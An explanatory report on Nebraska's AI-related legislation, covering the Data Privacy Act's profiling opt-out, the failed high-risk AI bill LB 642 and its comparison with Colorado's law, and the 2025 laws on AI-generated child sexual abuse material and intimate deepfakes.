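# Nebraska's bills and laws on artificial intelligence, deepfakes and data privacy

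## The Data Privacy Act of 2024 and its rules on automated profiling

Nebraska passed the Data Privacy Act in 2024, and it has been in force since January 1, 2025. The Act lets residents opt out of some automated profiling, in which software assesses or predicts things about people from their personal data. It is one of several laws bearing on artificial intelligence (AI) that the state has passed since 2023. Others cover AI-made sexual images and children's safety online. A broader bill, on AI systems that make important decisions about people, failed.

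### How Nebraska makes and enforces a law

Nebraska is the only US state with a single-chamber legislature, which Nebraskans call the Unicameral. The legislature had two chambers for 68 years, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *History of a Unicameral* (2021), until voters abolished one in 1934. Its 49 senators run without party labels on the ballot, though most have a known party.

A senator or a committee introduces a bill after the legislature convenes in January. A committee holds a hearing on it and decides whether to send it to the floor, where it needs 25 votes at each of three stages. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Lawmaking in Nebraska*, most compromises happen at the first stage, General File, which many people consider the crucial one. Senators can debate and amend the bill again at the second, Select File. At Final Reading, they must return the bill to Select File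 if they want to change the text. The governor then has five days to sign or veto the bill, and it becomes law if the governor does neither. Three-fifths of the senators can override a veto. A new law normally takes effect three months after the legislature adjourns, but senators can bring the date forward by adding an emergency clause, which takes 33 votes, according to *The Legislative Process*, a guide from the state teachers' union, NSEA.

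Each legislature lasts two years, with one session a year, and a bill still alive at the end of the first session carries over to the second. The Nebraska Legislature's *Chronology of Bills* (2024) labels its first entry, LB (Legislative Bill) 1, a "Carryover bill". Bills that have not passed by the end of the second year die, or are formally "indefinitely postponed". Most bills end this way. In the index of that legislature's bills by NARD (2024), the association of the state's natural resources districts, the postponed bills filled almost ninety pages and those the governor had approved fewer than thirty.

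The same index lists interim studies separately. An interim study is an inquiry that a legislative resolution (LR) authorizes a committee to make between sessions. It can lead to a bill in the next session, but it does not itself change any law.

Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, is largely responsible for enforcing consumer law and can sue companies on the state's behalf. Only the attorney general can sue under the Data Privacy Act.

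### From LB 1294 to LB 1074

Senator Eliot Bostar proposed the Data Privacy Act in 2024 as LB 1294, which never left committee. In late March, senators put its text into LB 1074, a 139-page bill, according to Byte Back (2024), a law firm's privacy blog. The rest of LB 1074 dealt with matters such as banking, securities, credit unions and vital records. The bill passed on April 11, 2024 by 47 votes to none, with two senators excused. It had an emergency clause, but the privacy act kept its own later starting date. Because senators voted on the whole package, the unanimous result is weak evidence of what they thought about any one clause, including those on profiling.

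The bill met more criticism outside the legislature. Communications Daily's *Nebraska Lawmakers Pass Texas-Style Privacy Bill* (2024) reported that Consumer Reports thought it was too easy on businesses, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, thought its differences from other states' laws would add to businesses' burden.

Governor Jim Pillen signed the Act on April 17, 2024, the date given in Hunton's *Nebraska Enacts Comprehensive State Privacy Law* (2024). DataGuidance's *Nebraska* (2024) gives April 18, and Troutman Pepper's *Nebraska Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2024) gives April 12. The legislative action line, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) reproduces, is dated April 18 but reads "Approved by Governor on April 17, 2024". The official chronology has the same one-day lag for LB 1, listing a February 13 signature under February 14.

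Nebraska's drafters copied the substance of the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which had been an outlier because most states followed Connecticut and Virginia, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Nebraska Passes Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2024). They mainly adopted the way Texas decides which businesses to regulate.

### Which businesses the act covers

The act (Nebraska Revised Statutes, sections 87-1101 to 87-1130) applies to a business that operates in Nebraska or makes something residents use, if it also processes or sells personal data and is not a small business under the federal Small Business Act as it stood on January 1, 2024. Unlike most other states' privacy laws, the act sets no minimum number of customers, as SHRM notes in *Nebraska Enacts a Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2024). It sets no revenue threshold either, but revenue can still matter because the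 federal size standards vary by industry, using headcount for some and annual receipts for others.

Whether the act covers a company does not depend on how much data it holds. A ten-person firm that scores half a million Nebraskans would normally be outside the act, while a national retailer with forty customers in Omaha is inside it. Small businesses' only duty, under section 87-1118, is to get consent before they sell sensitive data, which includes health diagnoses, religious beliefs, immigration status and precise location. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Data Privacy Homepage* repeats the three conditions for businesses and warns small ones about the penalty. A separate measure, the Nebraska Legislature's *Agricultural Data Privacy Act*, covers data from farms and farm equipment.

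The act places most of its duties on the controller, the business that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and must help the controller comply.

### What counts as profiling

Section 87-1102(25) defines profiling as "any form of solely automated processing performed on personal data" that is meant to assess or predict certain aspects of a person whom the data identifies or could identify. The aspects it lists are the person's health, finances, tastes and interests, how reliable the person is, how he or she behaves, and where he or she is or goes. The act never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the definition applies equally to a neural network and a spreadsheet formula.

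The Nebraska law firm Baird Holm calls this definition broad in *Nebraska Adopts Consumer Data Privacy Law Special Category Provisions*, and the list of aspects does include nearly anything a company might want to know about a customer. But the definition covers only processing that is solely automated. If an employee adjusts each score before anyone uses it, the company can argue that no profiling took place, and the act sets no minimum for how much the employee has to do.

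"Solely" describes the processing, though, not the decision that follows. On the most natural reading, a fully automated tenant score is still profiling, and the applicant can still object to it, even if a leasing manager reads the score and then chooses a tenant personally.

### Which decisions count

Under section 87-1107 a consumer may opt out of targeted advertising, of the sale of personal data, and of profiling "in furtherance of a decision that produces a legal or similarly significant effect". Section 87-1102(11) limits such decisions to those by which a controller provides or denies one of the following:

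- financial and lending services
- housing, insurance or health care
- enrollment in education
- employment opportunities
- criminal justice
- basic necessities, such as food and water

The test is whether the controller provides or denies something such as housing or a loan, so it is unclear whether a higher rent or a worse interest rate counts. The same controller must also make the decision. This seems to exclude a company that only sells scores to landlords, although the act may still cover a landlord who buys them.

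The exemptions in section 87-1103 remove much of what the list appears to cover. They apply to financial institutions and their affiliates, health care providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy rules, colleges and universities, nonprofits, electric and gas utilities, and all state and local agencies. This excludes most lending, most health care, college admissions and criminal justice. Section 87-1104 also exempts credit-report data to the extent that federal law already regulates its use, which matters for tenant screening. The opt-out applies more clearly to a supermarket chain, or to a large private landlord that scores applicants from its own records, than to a bank.

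The right to opt out of profiling covers decisions about "employment opportunities," but the act defines a consumer as a resident acting "only in an individual or household context" and expressly excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Section 87-1104(15) also exempts data about a job applicant, to the extent that the business collects and uses it for the application. An applicant whose résumé a program rejects therefore has no right to opt out. The right may still apply when an employer profiles an applicant using data from elsewhere, such as a shopping history, because the employer did not collect that data in the course of the application. The employer could respond that a job seeker is not a consumer at all, and the text offers considerable support for that argument.

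### Making a request

The profiling may continue until the consumer opts out, and the consumer may not know about it. A controller that sells data or targets advertising must say so conspicuously and explain how to opt out (section 87-1114), but the act has no matching rule for profiling. The general privacy notice must state the purpose of the processing and how to exercise each right, but a renter could read it and still not learn that a program scores applicants.

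Section 87-1111 lets a consumer use a browser setting or an authorized agent to opt out of advertising and data sales, but not of profiling. To opt out of profiling, the consumer has to contact each company separately. Each controller must offer at least two secure ways to submit a request and may not require the consumer to create a new account, though it may decline a request if reasonable efforts fail to confirm who sent it.

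The controller has 45 days to respond to a consumer's request. It can extend this deadline once, by another 45 days, if the complexity or number of the consumer's requests makes that reasonably necessary and it explains the delay within the first 45 days. If it refuses, it must give its justification and instructions for an appeal within 45 days of the request. The controller also decides the appeal, and has 60 days to answer in writing with reasons. If it denies the appeal, it must give the consumer a link for submitting a complaint to the attorney general. If the controller refuses a request on day 45 and the consumer appeals that day, the final answer may not come until day 105.

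That is slow compared with the decisions themselves. Software can reject a rental application in seconds, and the act does not require the landlord to hold the apartment while a request is pending.

Section 87-1112 forbids controllers from punishing consumers for using their rights, for instance by charging them more, but it also allows a different price or level of quality for a consumer who has opted out. It is unclear how much protection remains. Section 87-1126 also lets controllers detect fraud and guard against security incidents, so a controller may well continue fraud scoring over a consumer's objection.

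A successful opt-out request only stops the profiling. The act gives consumers no right to an explanation of a decision or to have a human reconsider it, and it does not require companies to test their software for bias. Consumers can appeal a company's refusal of their opt-out request, but the appeal does not cover the decision itself, such as the denial of an apartment. They can also ask for access to their personal data and correct errors in it, which may help if a wrong address or income figure affected the decision, but the company need not disclose trade secrets. LB 642 (2025), the failed bill on AI in important decisions, referred back to this opt-out.

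### Data protection assessments

The nearest thing to a check on the software itself is the data protection assessment, a written weighing of the benefits of some processing against its risks to consumers. Section 87-1116 requires one for profiling that carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of any of these:

- unfair or deceptive treatment, or an unlawful disparate impact (disproportionate harm to a legally protected group, even without intent)
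- financial, physical or reputational injury
- an intrusion on private affairs that a reasonable person would find offensive
- other substantial injury

Targeted advertising, data sales and the processing of sensitive data also each require an assessment, whatever the risk. The duty to assess profiling is in one respect wider than the opt-out, because it applies even when the profiling is not used for a decision about housing, credit or the like. For example, a company that profiles shoppers to find those most likely to fall for a misleading offer would have to do an assessment, even though the shoppers could not use the profiling opt-out.

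The controller writes the assessment itself and must consider any safeguards, the use of de-identified data, consumers' reasonable expectations, the context, and its relationship with the people concerned. One assessment can cover a set of similar operations. The act does not require the controller to measure error rates across groups, or to stop if the risks outweigh the benefits. Assessments are confidential, but the attorney general can demand one during an investigation, so the practical value of the duty depends on how often that office does so.

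### Enforcement and the right to cure

Section 87-1119 gives the attorney general sole authority to enforce the act. Section 87-1125 rules out a private right of action, which many consumer laws include so that an injured person can sue. The attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents before any lawsuit begins.

Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a written notice that identifies the provisions at issue, and then wait 30 days. If the company fixes the problem within that time, documents the fix and promises in writing not to repeat the violation, the attorney general may not sue. This "right to cure" has no expiry date under section 87-1122, which the legislature has not amended since 2024. A company that fails to cure, or that breaks its written promise, faces a civil penalty of up to $7,500 for each violation. The attorney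 general can also seek a court order and recover legal costs.

Suppose a large landlord ignores 200 valid requests to opt out of tenant scoring, and the attorney general sends it a notice on March 1. The landlord owes no penalty if it honors all 200 requests by March 31 and supplies the documents and the promise. If it does nothing, the maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the act does not define. The maximum is $1.5 million (200 × $7,500) if each ignored request is a violation, and $7,500 if a court treats the whole failure as one violation.

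The 200 renters receive nothing under the act in either case, because the penalties go to the state. The act also does not define a cure, and honoring a request in March may be little use to someone the software rejected in January.

No enforcement action under the act had come to light by late 2026. None of the announcements in the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Archived News* from June 2025 to November 20, 2026 mentions a Data Privacy Act case in its title. Titles do not list every legal claim, so a lawsuit announced under another title could include a claim under the act. Companies may also have received notices of violations and corrected the violations privately, since the act does not require the attorney general to publish the notices.

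Attorney General Mike Hilgers's clearest example of privacy enforcement relies on laws older than the Data Privacy Act. In July 2025 he sued General Motors over the collection and sale of driving data, citing the state's Consumer Protection Act and Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to his office's *Attorney General Mike Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against General Motors for Deceptive Collection*. He may have chosen the older laws partly because the Data Privacy Act's 30-day notice applies only to suits under that act. Penalties under older laws can be lower, however. The statutes at issue in the state's data-breach suit against the health payments company Change Healthcare carry $2,000 per violation, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska AG files lawsuit against Change Healthcare over security data breach*.

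A possible exception is the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against the telehealth company Hims & Hers. In November 2026, the commission (FTC, 2026) announced that five more states, including Nebraska, had joined the suit. It alleges that the company shared customers' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. The FTC's case summary does not cite any Nebraska statute, and the allegations concern advertising and billing, not profiling.

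## LB 642, the failed bill on high-risk AI and discrimination

Senator Eliot Bostar, who had also proposed the Data Privacy Act, introduced LB 642, the Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, on January 22, 2025. His *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (Bostar, 2025) described the bill as a safeguard against algorithmic discrimination, with "clear rules and guardrails" for the companies that build and use high-risk AI. If a landlord's software rejected a renter, for example, the bill would have entitled her to a reason for the decision and a chance to appeal it, neither of which the Data Privacy Act provides.

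A year earlier, in March 2024, a senator had introduced LR 430, which called for an interim study of AI's impact on the state's private and public sectors, including the technology and insurance industries. LegiScan's *NE LR430* lists no action after the resolution's referral to the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee on April 5, 2024. It is unclear whether the committee then held a hearing or wrote a report, and no one mentioned either at the hearing on LB 642.

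### Which systems the bill covered

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 642* (2025) reserves most of its duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if, when deployed, it "makes a consequential decision without human review or intervention". A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms:

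- education or employment
- a loan, insurance or housing
- health care or legal services
- an essential government service
- pardon, parole, probation or release

Because the bill includes the words "cost or terms", a higher rent would clearly count, while the Data Privacy Act leaves that question open. The bill defines a consumer as any Nebraska resident, so it would also have protected job applicants, whom the privacy act largely leaves out. The entry on parole might have had less effect, because the bill's duties fall on a "person doing business in this state", which may not describe a parole board.

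LB 642 defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that violates existing state or federal anti-discrimination law, so it would not have outlawed any new kind of discrimination. It would have required companies to look for discrimination that was already illegal and to tell people when software had made a decision about them.

### Duties of developers and deployers

LB 642 would have covered developers, who build or substantially modify high-risk AI systems, and deployers, who use them. From February 1, 2026, both would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known risks of algorithmic discrimination. A court would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it met the bill's more specific requirements, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

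Under LB 642, developers would mainly have had to give deployers documents covering the kinds of data used to train a high-risk system, its purpose and limitations, how the developer tested it for discrimination before release, and how a person should monitor it. The public would have received only a summary of the types of high-risk systems the developer offers and how it manages known risks. If the developer's own tests showed that a system had probably caused discrimination, or a deployer credibly reported that it had, the developer would have had to warn all known deployers "without unreasonable delay". Developers could have left trade secrets out of any of these disclosures.

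The bill would have required deployers to have a risk management program. It would have presumed a system compliant if the system conformed to either the AI Risk Management Framework, from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, as those standards stood on January 1, 2025. Deployers would also have had to complete an impact assessment for each system, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, data, performance measures and monitoring, any known risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done to address that risk.

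Consumers would mostly have noticed the notices. Before using a high-risk system on someone, the deployer would have had to tell that person, describe the system in plain language and, where it applied, explain the privacy act's right to opt out of profiling. After an adverse decision, it would have owed the person:

- the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and what data it used, from which sources
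- a chance to correct wrong personal data
- a chance to appeal, with human review "if technically feasible"

The bill set no deadline for giving the reasons or for the appeal, so a renter might have won her appeal after the landlord had rented the apartment to someone else.

A separate rule would have covered any AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether high-risk or not. The company would have had to tell consumers that they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

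### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, so consumers could not have sued under it. They could still have sued under other laws, such as those on fair housing, and the presumption of reasonable care would not have helped a company defend against those claims.

Before suing, the attorney general would have had to describe the violation to the company and give it 90 days to fix the problem, compared with 30 days under the Data Privacy Act. The bill sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline and does not refer to one in another statute, so it is hard to tell what a lawsuit would have cost the company.

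The bill also offers a defense to companies that find and fix their own violations through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. To use it, a company must otherwise comply with both the NIST framework and the ISO standard, or with an alternative that the attorney general accepts.

### A landlord's screening tool

Suppose a landlord in Omaha with 80 employees uses a tool that automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 600, and no one on the staff reviews the rejections. The tool would have been high-risk under LB 642 because it makes housing decisions without human review, and a rejected applicant would have been able to ask why and appeal.

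If the landlord changed one setting so that the tool only produced the score and a clerk read it and decided, the tool would no longer meet the bill's definition of high-risk, because a person would review each application. The bill also excluded systems intended for a preparatory task before an assessment, which may describe scoring. The applicant would have lost her rights under LB 642, but she would probably still have had the Data Privacy Act's opt-out.

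The applicant could have relied on the term "substantial factor". The notice duty applies when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in making one, and the duty to give reasons has similar wording. The bill defines a substantial factor to include any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a consumer that serves as a basis for the decision. The clerk's score fits that definition well, but both duties require a high-risk system, and the clerk's tool is not one. She could reply that this reading makes the term pointless, and courts try to avoid such readings.

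The term does have a use when a tool makes some decisions alone and informs a person's decision in others. If the tool rejects everyone below 500 and passes the rest to the clerk, it makes some decisions alone, so it is high-risk. The landlord would then arguably also owe reasons to the people the clerk turns down, if the clerk relied on the score.

The bill does not define human review. Another definition includes the phrase "meaningful consideration by a human", but the definition of a high-risk system does not require the review to be meaningful. A landlord whose clerk approved each of the tool's recommendations in two seconds could have argued that the bill did not apply. Many companies could probably have avoided most of the bill's duties this way at little cost.

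### What the exemptions left

The bill exempts insurers subject to Nebraska's Unfair Insurance Trade Practices Act and the developers of their AI systems. It exempts banks and credit unions only if their regulators examine them under published rules on high-risk AI that require regular audits and that the attorney general considers at least as strict as the bill.

A later clause seems intended to exempt all creditors covered by the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But it begins "This section does not apply to", and that section is the list of exemptions, so the clause, taken literally, would take the exemptions away from those creditors. The state's community bankers told senators that the two banking provisions conflicted slightly and that a forthcoming amendment would clarify them.

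Most chatbots would not have been high-risk either. The bill would have excluded technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language if an acceptable use policy prohibited unlawful or harmful content. It would also have exempted anyone providing AI-generated health care recommendations if a health care provider took part in carrying them out.

LB 642 would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement about their systems. To qualify, they would have had to avoid training the system on their own data, use it as the developer intended, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They would still have had to give people notice, reasons and a chance to appeal.

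That would have left mainly employers, landlords, schools, colleges and legal services covered, and only where they let software decide alone. Some lenders might also have been covered, depending on how a court read the clause on creditors.

### Comparison with Colorado

Much of LB 642 follows the wording of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the Colorado AI Act, but Bostar's bill is less strict on companies in several important ways.

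| | LB 642 | Colorado's SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Makes a consequential decision without human review or intervention | Makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one |
| Reasonable care | Against known risks | Against known or reasonably foreseeable risks |
| Time to cure after official notice | 90 days | None |
| Insurers | Exempt if subject to the general law on unfair insurance practices | Compliant if subject to Colorado's specific rules on insurers' algorithms |
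| Spreadsheets, most chatbots and other listed tools | Never high-risk | High-risk if they make, or are a substantial factor in, a consequential decision |

Colorado's act would have covered the Omaha landlord's tool even with the clerk in place, because the score helps make the decision and can change its outcome.

The difference between known and foreseeable risks affects how much a company can gain from testing. A Colorado developer that never tested its product could have been liable for a risk it should have foreseen, while a Nebraska developer could have answered that it did not know of the risk. LB 642 keeps "reasonably foreseeable" only in the list of limitations that a developer must give to deployers.

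Bostar also left out some of Colorado's checks, including a yearly impact assessment and a requirement that companies report to the attorney general when they discovered that their system had caused discrimination. Both texts give a defense to companies that find and fix their own violations, but Colorado's attorney general did not have to warn a company before suing.

Colorado's act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, 2026. Three days later a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, according to the legal news site LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before the old act's start date of June 30, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright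 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It still requires companies to notify consumers, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide human review. It also gives companies 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The attorney general may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030.

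Colorado has moved toward LB 642 on cure periods but not on human involvement. Its new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision, including by scoring or ranking people, so it would still cover the clerk's tool.

### The hearing of February 6, 2025

The Judiciary Committee held the bill's only hearing. Bostar had prepared an amendment in response to industry comments, but a computer outage kept it from reaching the committee, according to the transcript from the Nebraska Legislature (2025). Senators and witnesses therefore discussed a version of the bill that Bostar already intended to change.

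The one witness who spoke in favor, a Lincoln resident, supported the bill only with amendments and asked whether there would be penalties for misuse. Five organizations opposed it: Tech Nebraska, a trade association that also spoke for three chambers of commerce; the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition; the Abundance Institute; the Cicero Institute; and Americans for Prosperity. Four neutral witnesses represented Nebraska's insurers, its community bankers, the technology executives' network TechNet, and the James Madison Institute, a Florida policy group whose witness nevertheless warned against overregulation. The committee also received six written comments in favor and seven against.

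The Abundance Institute argued that the bill duplicated laws that already forbid discrimination, an objection Bostar did not answer directly. The prohibition itself did duplicate those laws, as the bill's definition makes clear. But the bill's notices would have made the laws easier to use for someone like a renter who did not know that software had rejected her.

Several opponents objected to the cost of compliance. Tech Nebraska said it would burden small and medium-sized firms, and that a small firm would lose its exemption by putting its own data into an AI system. The bill was narrower, and would have removed the exemption if the firm used its data to train the system. The Chamber of Progress complained of "regular and repetitive audits" and the exposure of business strategy. LB 642 would have required a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and most companies would have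 had to show their assessments only to the attorney general, during an investigation.

Americans for Prosperity called terms such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor" too vague, and the screening example gives some support to the complaint about "substantial factor". The Abundance Institute said the definition of AI covered calculators and spreadsheets. The bill expressly excludes both from its high-risk rules. The Cicero Institute feared that the bill would transfer broad rulemaking power to officials, but unlike Colorado's act, it gives the attorney general no general power to make rules.

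Tech Nebraska also warned of a patchwork of state laws. The committee's chair, Carolyn Bosn, asked why Nebraska would be at a disadvantage if other states were imposing the same burden, and the association's director replied that each state's requirements differed. Bostar objected that opponents were complaining that his bill resembled other states' bills while also saying they wanted the same law everywhere.

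The Abundance Institute said that developers of open models, which anyone can download and use, could not comply because they could not know or control later uses. The bill partly meets this concern by limiting the duty of care to known risks from "intended and contracted uses", but it does not exempt open models from the paperwork. Bostar did not address the point.

Bostar's main reply was that every group that had brought him proposed changes before the hearing had got what it wanted, and that only groups that had not done so came to oppose the bill. The bankers had indeed moved from opposition to neutrality, and TechNet, which had submitted amendments, was also neutral. Tech Nebraska's case was less clear, because its director said that some of its members had been talking to Bostar's office. Americans for Prosperity doubted that any amendment could win its support, which Bostar attributed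 to "a lack of imagination".

Bostar also said he was caught in the middle, because groups that usually favor consumer protection laws had told him the bill was too weak. None of those groups testified, so the senators heard in detail from businesses and free-market groups but only secondhand from those who wanted stricter rules.

### The end of the bill

Bosn had told one opponent that she was "a fan of guardrails", but her committee did not advance the bill. The bill carried over to the 2026 session, and the legislature indefinitely postponed it on April 17, 2026. LegiScan's *NE LB642* lists no committee vote, no amendments and no reason for the postponement. Parts of Bostar's later chatbot bill, LB 1185, became law that year.

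The Nebraska Legislature's *LR421* (2026) assigns the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee another study, this time of state and federal AI legislation, to inform future Nebraska bills.

### Narrower rules for insurers

Nebraska did adopt rules on AI in insurance, the industry that LB 642 exempted. Robert Bell, the director of the Nebraska Insurance Federation, testified at the LB 642 hearing that in June 2024 the state's Department of Insurance had adopted a bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin follows a model that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, approved in late 2023. About half the states had adopted the model by the time of the hearing.

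The bulletin is guidance based on the department's existing powers. Bell said it reminds insurers that insurance law still applies when they use AI and tells them what to expect when the department examines them.

LB 77 (2025) concerns health insurers' use of AI in prior authorization, the approval an insurer may require before it pays for a treatment. LB 642 would not have covered an insurer's refusal, even one made entirely by software.

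## Deepfakes and children's safety online

On February 6, 2025, right after its hearing on LB 642, the Judiciary Committee heard LB 172, Senator Brian Hardin's bill to criminalize computer-generated sexual images of children. LB 172 got a very different reception from LB 642, with 77 written comments in favor and none against, according to the Nebraska Legislature's transcript. Tanner Jones, an analyst at the advocacy group Cicero Action, supported LB 172 because it would punish people who misuse AI without restricting the technology itself.

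Senators later added the text of LB 172 to LB 383, a bill from Senator Tanya Storer that also restricts minors' social media accounts. LB 383 passed on May 14, 2025 by 46 votes to 3, according to the Nebraska Attorney General (2026).

### The gap in the old law

Nebraska's old child pornography statute covered sexually explicit depictions with "a child" as a participant or onlooker, and defined a child as a person below a certain age. That wording fits a recording of a real child, but it fits poorly when software has put a child's face on another body, and even worse when the child does not exist.

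Attorney General Mike Hilgers told the committee that possessing a sexually explicit recording of a real child was already a felony for adults. A fully artificial image was illegal only if it was obscene, and was then a Class I misdemeanor. The main gap was deepfakes that use part of a real child's image, such as the face, which he said were "potentially not criminalized".

Hardin described a girl whose classmate took her picture from social media, turned it into a pornographic video and sent it to phones around the school cafeteria. She had since spent about two years in counseling. Lieutenant Monty Lovelace of the State Patrol said Nebraska schools had dealt with students who used AI to make nude pictures of classmates and harassed them with the pictures. He said offenders no longer had to coerce a child into sending a nude photo, because they could make a fake one from an ordinary photo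 and use it for blackmail.

Lovelace also pointed to a gap unrelated to AI. The old law punished possessing, distributing and making the material, but not receiving it, so someone who deleted a file before the police arrived could escape prosecution.

### Images the law now covers

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 383* (2025) replaces "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) in the statute's title. Witnesses had asked for the change because the older term can imply consent. CSAM is now any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that does one of the following:

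- depicts a child, whether or not the image is obscene
- depicts a person with a child's identifiable physical features, whether or not the image is obscene
- is obscene and depicts a real or computer-generated person who is a child, would appear to a reasonable person to be one, or has a child's physical features

"Computer-generated" covers anything that someone creates, adapts or modifies with a computer, artificial intelligence or similar means. A computer-generated person need never have existed. The girl in Hardin's example would come under the second entry, because the video used her face. An image of an invented child can come only under the third, so the prosecution must prove obscenity. Under the Supreme Court's test, obscene material appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and has no serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value.

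LB 172 originally had no such requirement for artificial images. Hilgers said an amendment added it to comply with a 2002 Supreme Court precedent. In that case, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show a minor. A state may ban sexual recordings of real children even when they are not obscene, because making them harms a child. The court held that this reason does not apply when no child took part.

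The ruling also weakens several arguments that senators heard for LB 172. Hardin said that artificial images feed demand and embolden abusers, and Hilgers said that they would make it harder for the police to find real children in danger. The federal government made similar arguments in *Ashcroft*, but the court found that they did not justify banning images that were not obscene. Hilgers also made one newer argument, that AI models learn from pictures of real children. Benjamin Riggan, an engineering professor at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, confirmed that image generators depend on existing photographs and video. That does not show that any particular model learned from images of abuse. LB 383 does not depend on Hilgers's newer argument, because it bans fully artificial images only when they are obscene.

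*Ashcroft* left open whether a state can ban altered images of real children that are not obscene. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region that includes Nebraska, upheld a conviction for distributing such an image. That ruling supports the constitutionality of the second entry in the definition.

Charges for merely possessing a fully artificial image look more vulnerable. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a person just for having obscene material at home. Someone who downloaded such an image and never shared it could rely on that case, but a person who generated the image would also face a charge for making it.

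Mark Dishaw, an investigator with the Douglas County Sheriff's Office, hoped the bill would spare forensic examiners from determining whether a child was real. The final text does so only for obscene images. For other images, prosecutors must still prove that the image shows a real child or a real child's identifiable features. Hilgers could not imagine CSAM that was not obscene, and if he is right, the distinction will seldom matter. But the definition of sexually explicit conduct includes "erotic nudity", and a court might not find every such image obscene.

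### Penalties

The penalty depends on the offense and on the defendant's age. The prison terms below come from Nebraska's general sentencing law.

| Offense | Defendant under 19 | Defendant 19 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing or receiving CSAM | Class I misdemeanor (up to 1 year); Class IV felony for a repeat conviction (up to 2 years) | Class IIA felony (up to 20 years) |
| Possessing it with intent to distribute | Class IIIA felony (up to 3 years) | Class II felony (1 to 50 years) |
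| Making or distributing it | Class III felony (up to 4 years) | Class ID felony (3 to 50 years) |

A defendant previously convicted of certain sexual or violent crimes generally faces a Class IC felony, punishable by 5 to 50 years in prison. This does not apply to a defendant under 19 who repeats only the possession offense.

These penalties are the same for real and artificial images, so an adult who generates an obscene picture of an imaginary child commits the same class of felony as one who films the abuse of a real child. Before LB 383, according to Hilgers, the offense was a misdemeanor if the picture was artificial.

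### Teenagers who make images

The only opposition at the hearing came from the Nebraska Criminal Defense Attorneys Association, which objected to a single offense. Its representative, Spike Eickholt, worried about a 15-year-old who asks an AI app for a sexual picture of a classmate he has a crush on. The boy would commit a felony as soon as the app produced the picture, even if he showed it to no one, and might have to register as a sex offender for 25 years or more.

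Eickholt wanted a defense like the one the legislature created in 2019 for teenagers who exchange intimate photos. The committee's chair, Carolyn Bosn, initially thought that a first offense was only a misdemeanor. Eickholt replied that this was true of possessing an image but not of making one. Bosn and Storer both asked whether he wanted teenagers to face no consequences. He said that a lesser charge, or a defense for the first offense only, would also help.

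The final text gives young defendants a defense to a charge of making CSAM. Defendants under 18 can use it if they are less than four years apart in age from the child in the image, and 18-year-olds can use it if the child is at least 15. In both cases, the child must have "knowingly and voluntarily" generated and provided the image. The defense therefore fits a teenager who receives a photo that a girlfriend took of herself. It does not help the boy in Eickholt's example, because his classmate did not make or send the image. He would have to depend on the prosecutor's discretion.

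Senator Wendy DeBoer asked about teenagers who make deepfakes of themselves, and Eickholt thought the bill would probably apply to them. The final text defines a child as someone "other than the defendant", so a girl who makes a fake nude image of herself alone should be safe from prosecution if the image is not obscene. If it is obscene, she is less clearly protected, because the third part of the definition also covers people who only look like children.

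### Suing over a fake image

LB 383's criminal provisions do not protect adults, but LB 371 (2025) lets a person sue over a computer-generated intimate image that someone shared without consent.

Nebraska already had a civil law for real images, the Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act. Under the uniform version, which several states have adopted, the person suing must be identifiable in the image and must have suffered harm, which can be purely emotional. The defendant must have intentionally disclosed the image, or threatened to, knowing that the person did not consent or recklessly disregarding that possibility. A successful plaintiff can recover either compensation or a sum the court sets within a statutory limit, whichever is greater, plus any profit the defendant made. The court can also order the defendant to stop. LB 371 extends this kind of claim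 to computer-generated images.

A victim can decide for herself whether to bring a civil case, whereas a prosecutor decides whether to bring criminal charges. She also only has to show that her claims are more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. But she normally has to pay a lawyer to trace an anonymous sender, which the police can do at public expense, and she may win a judgment against a teenager who has no money.

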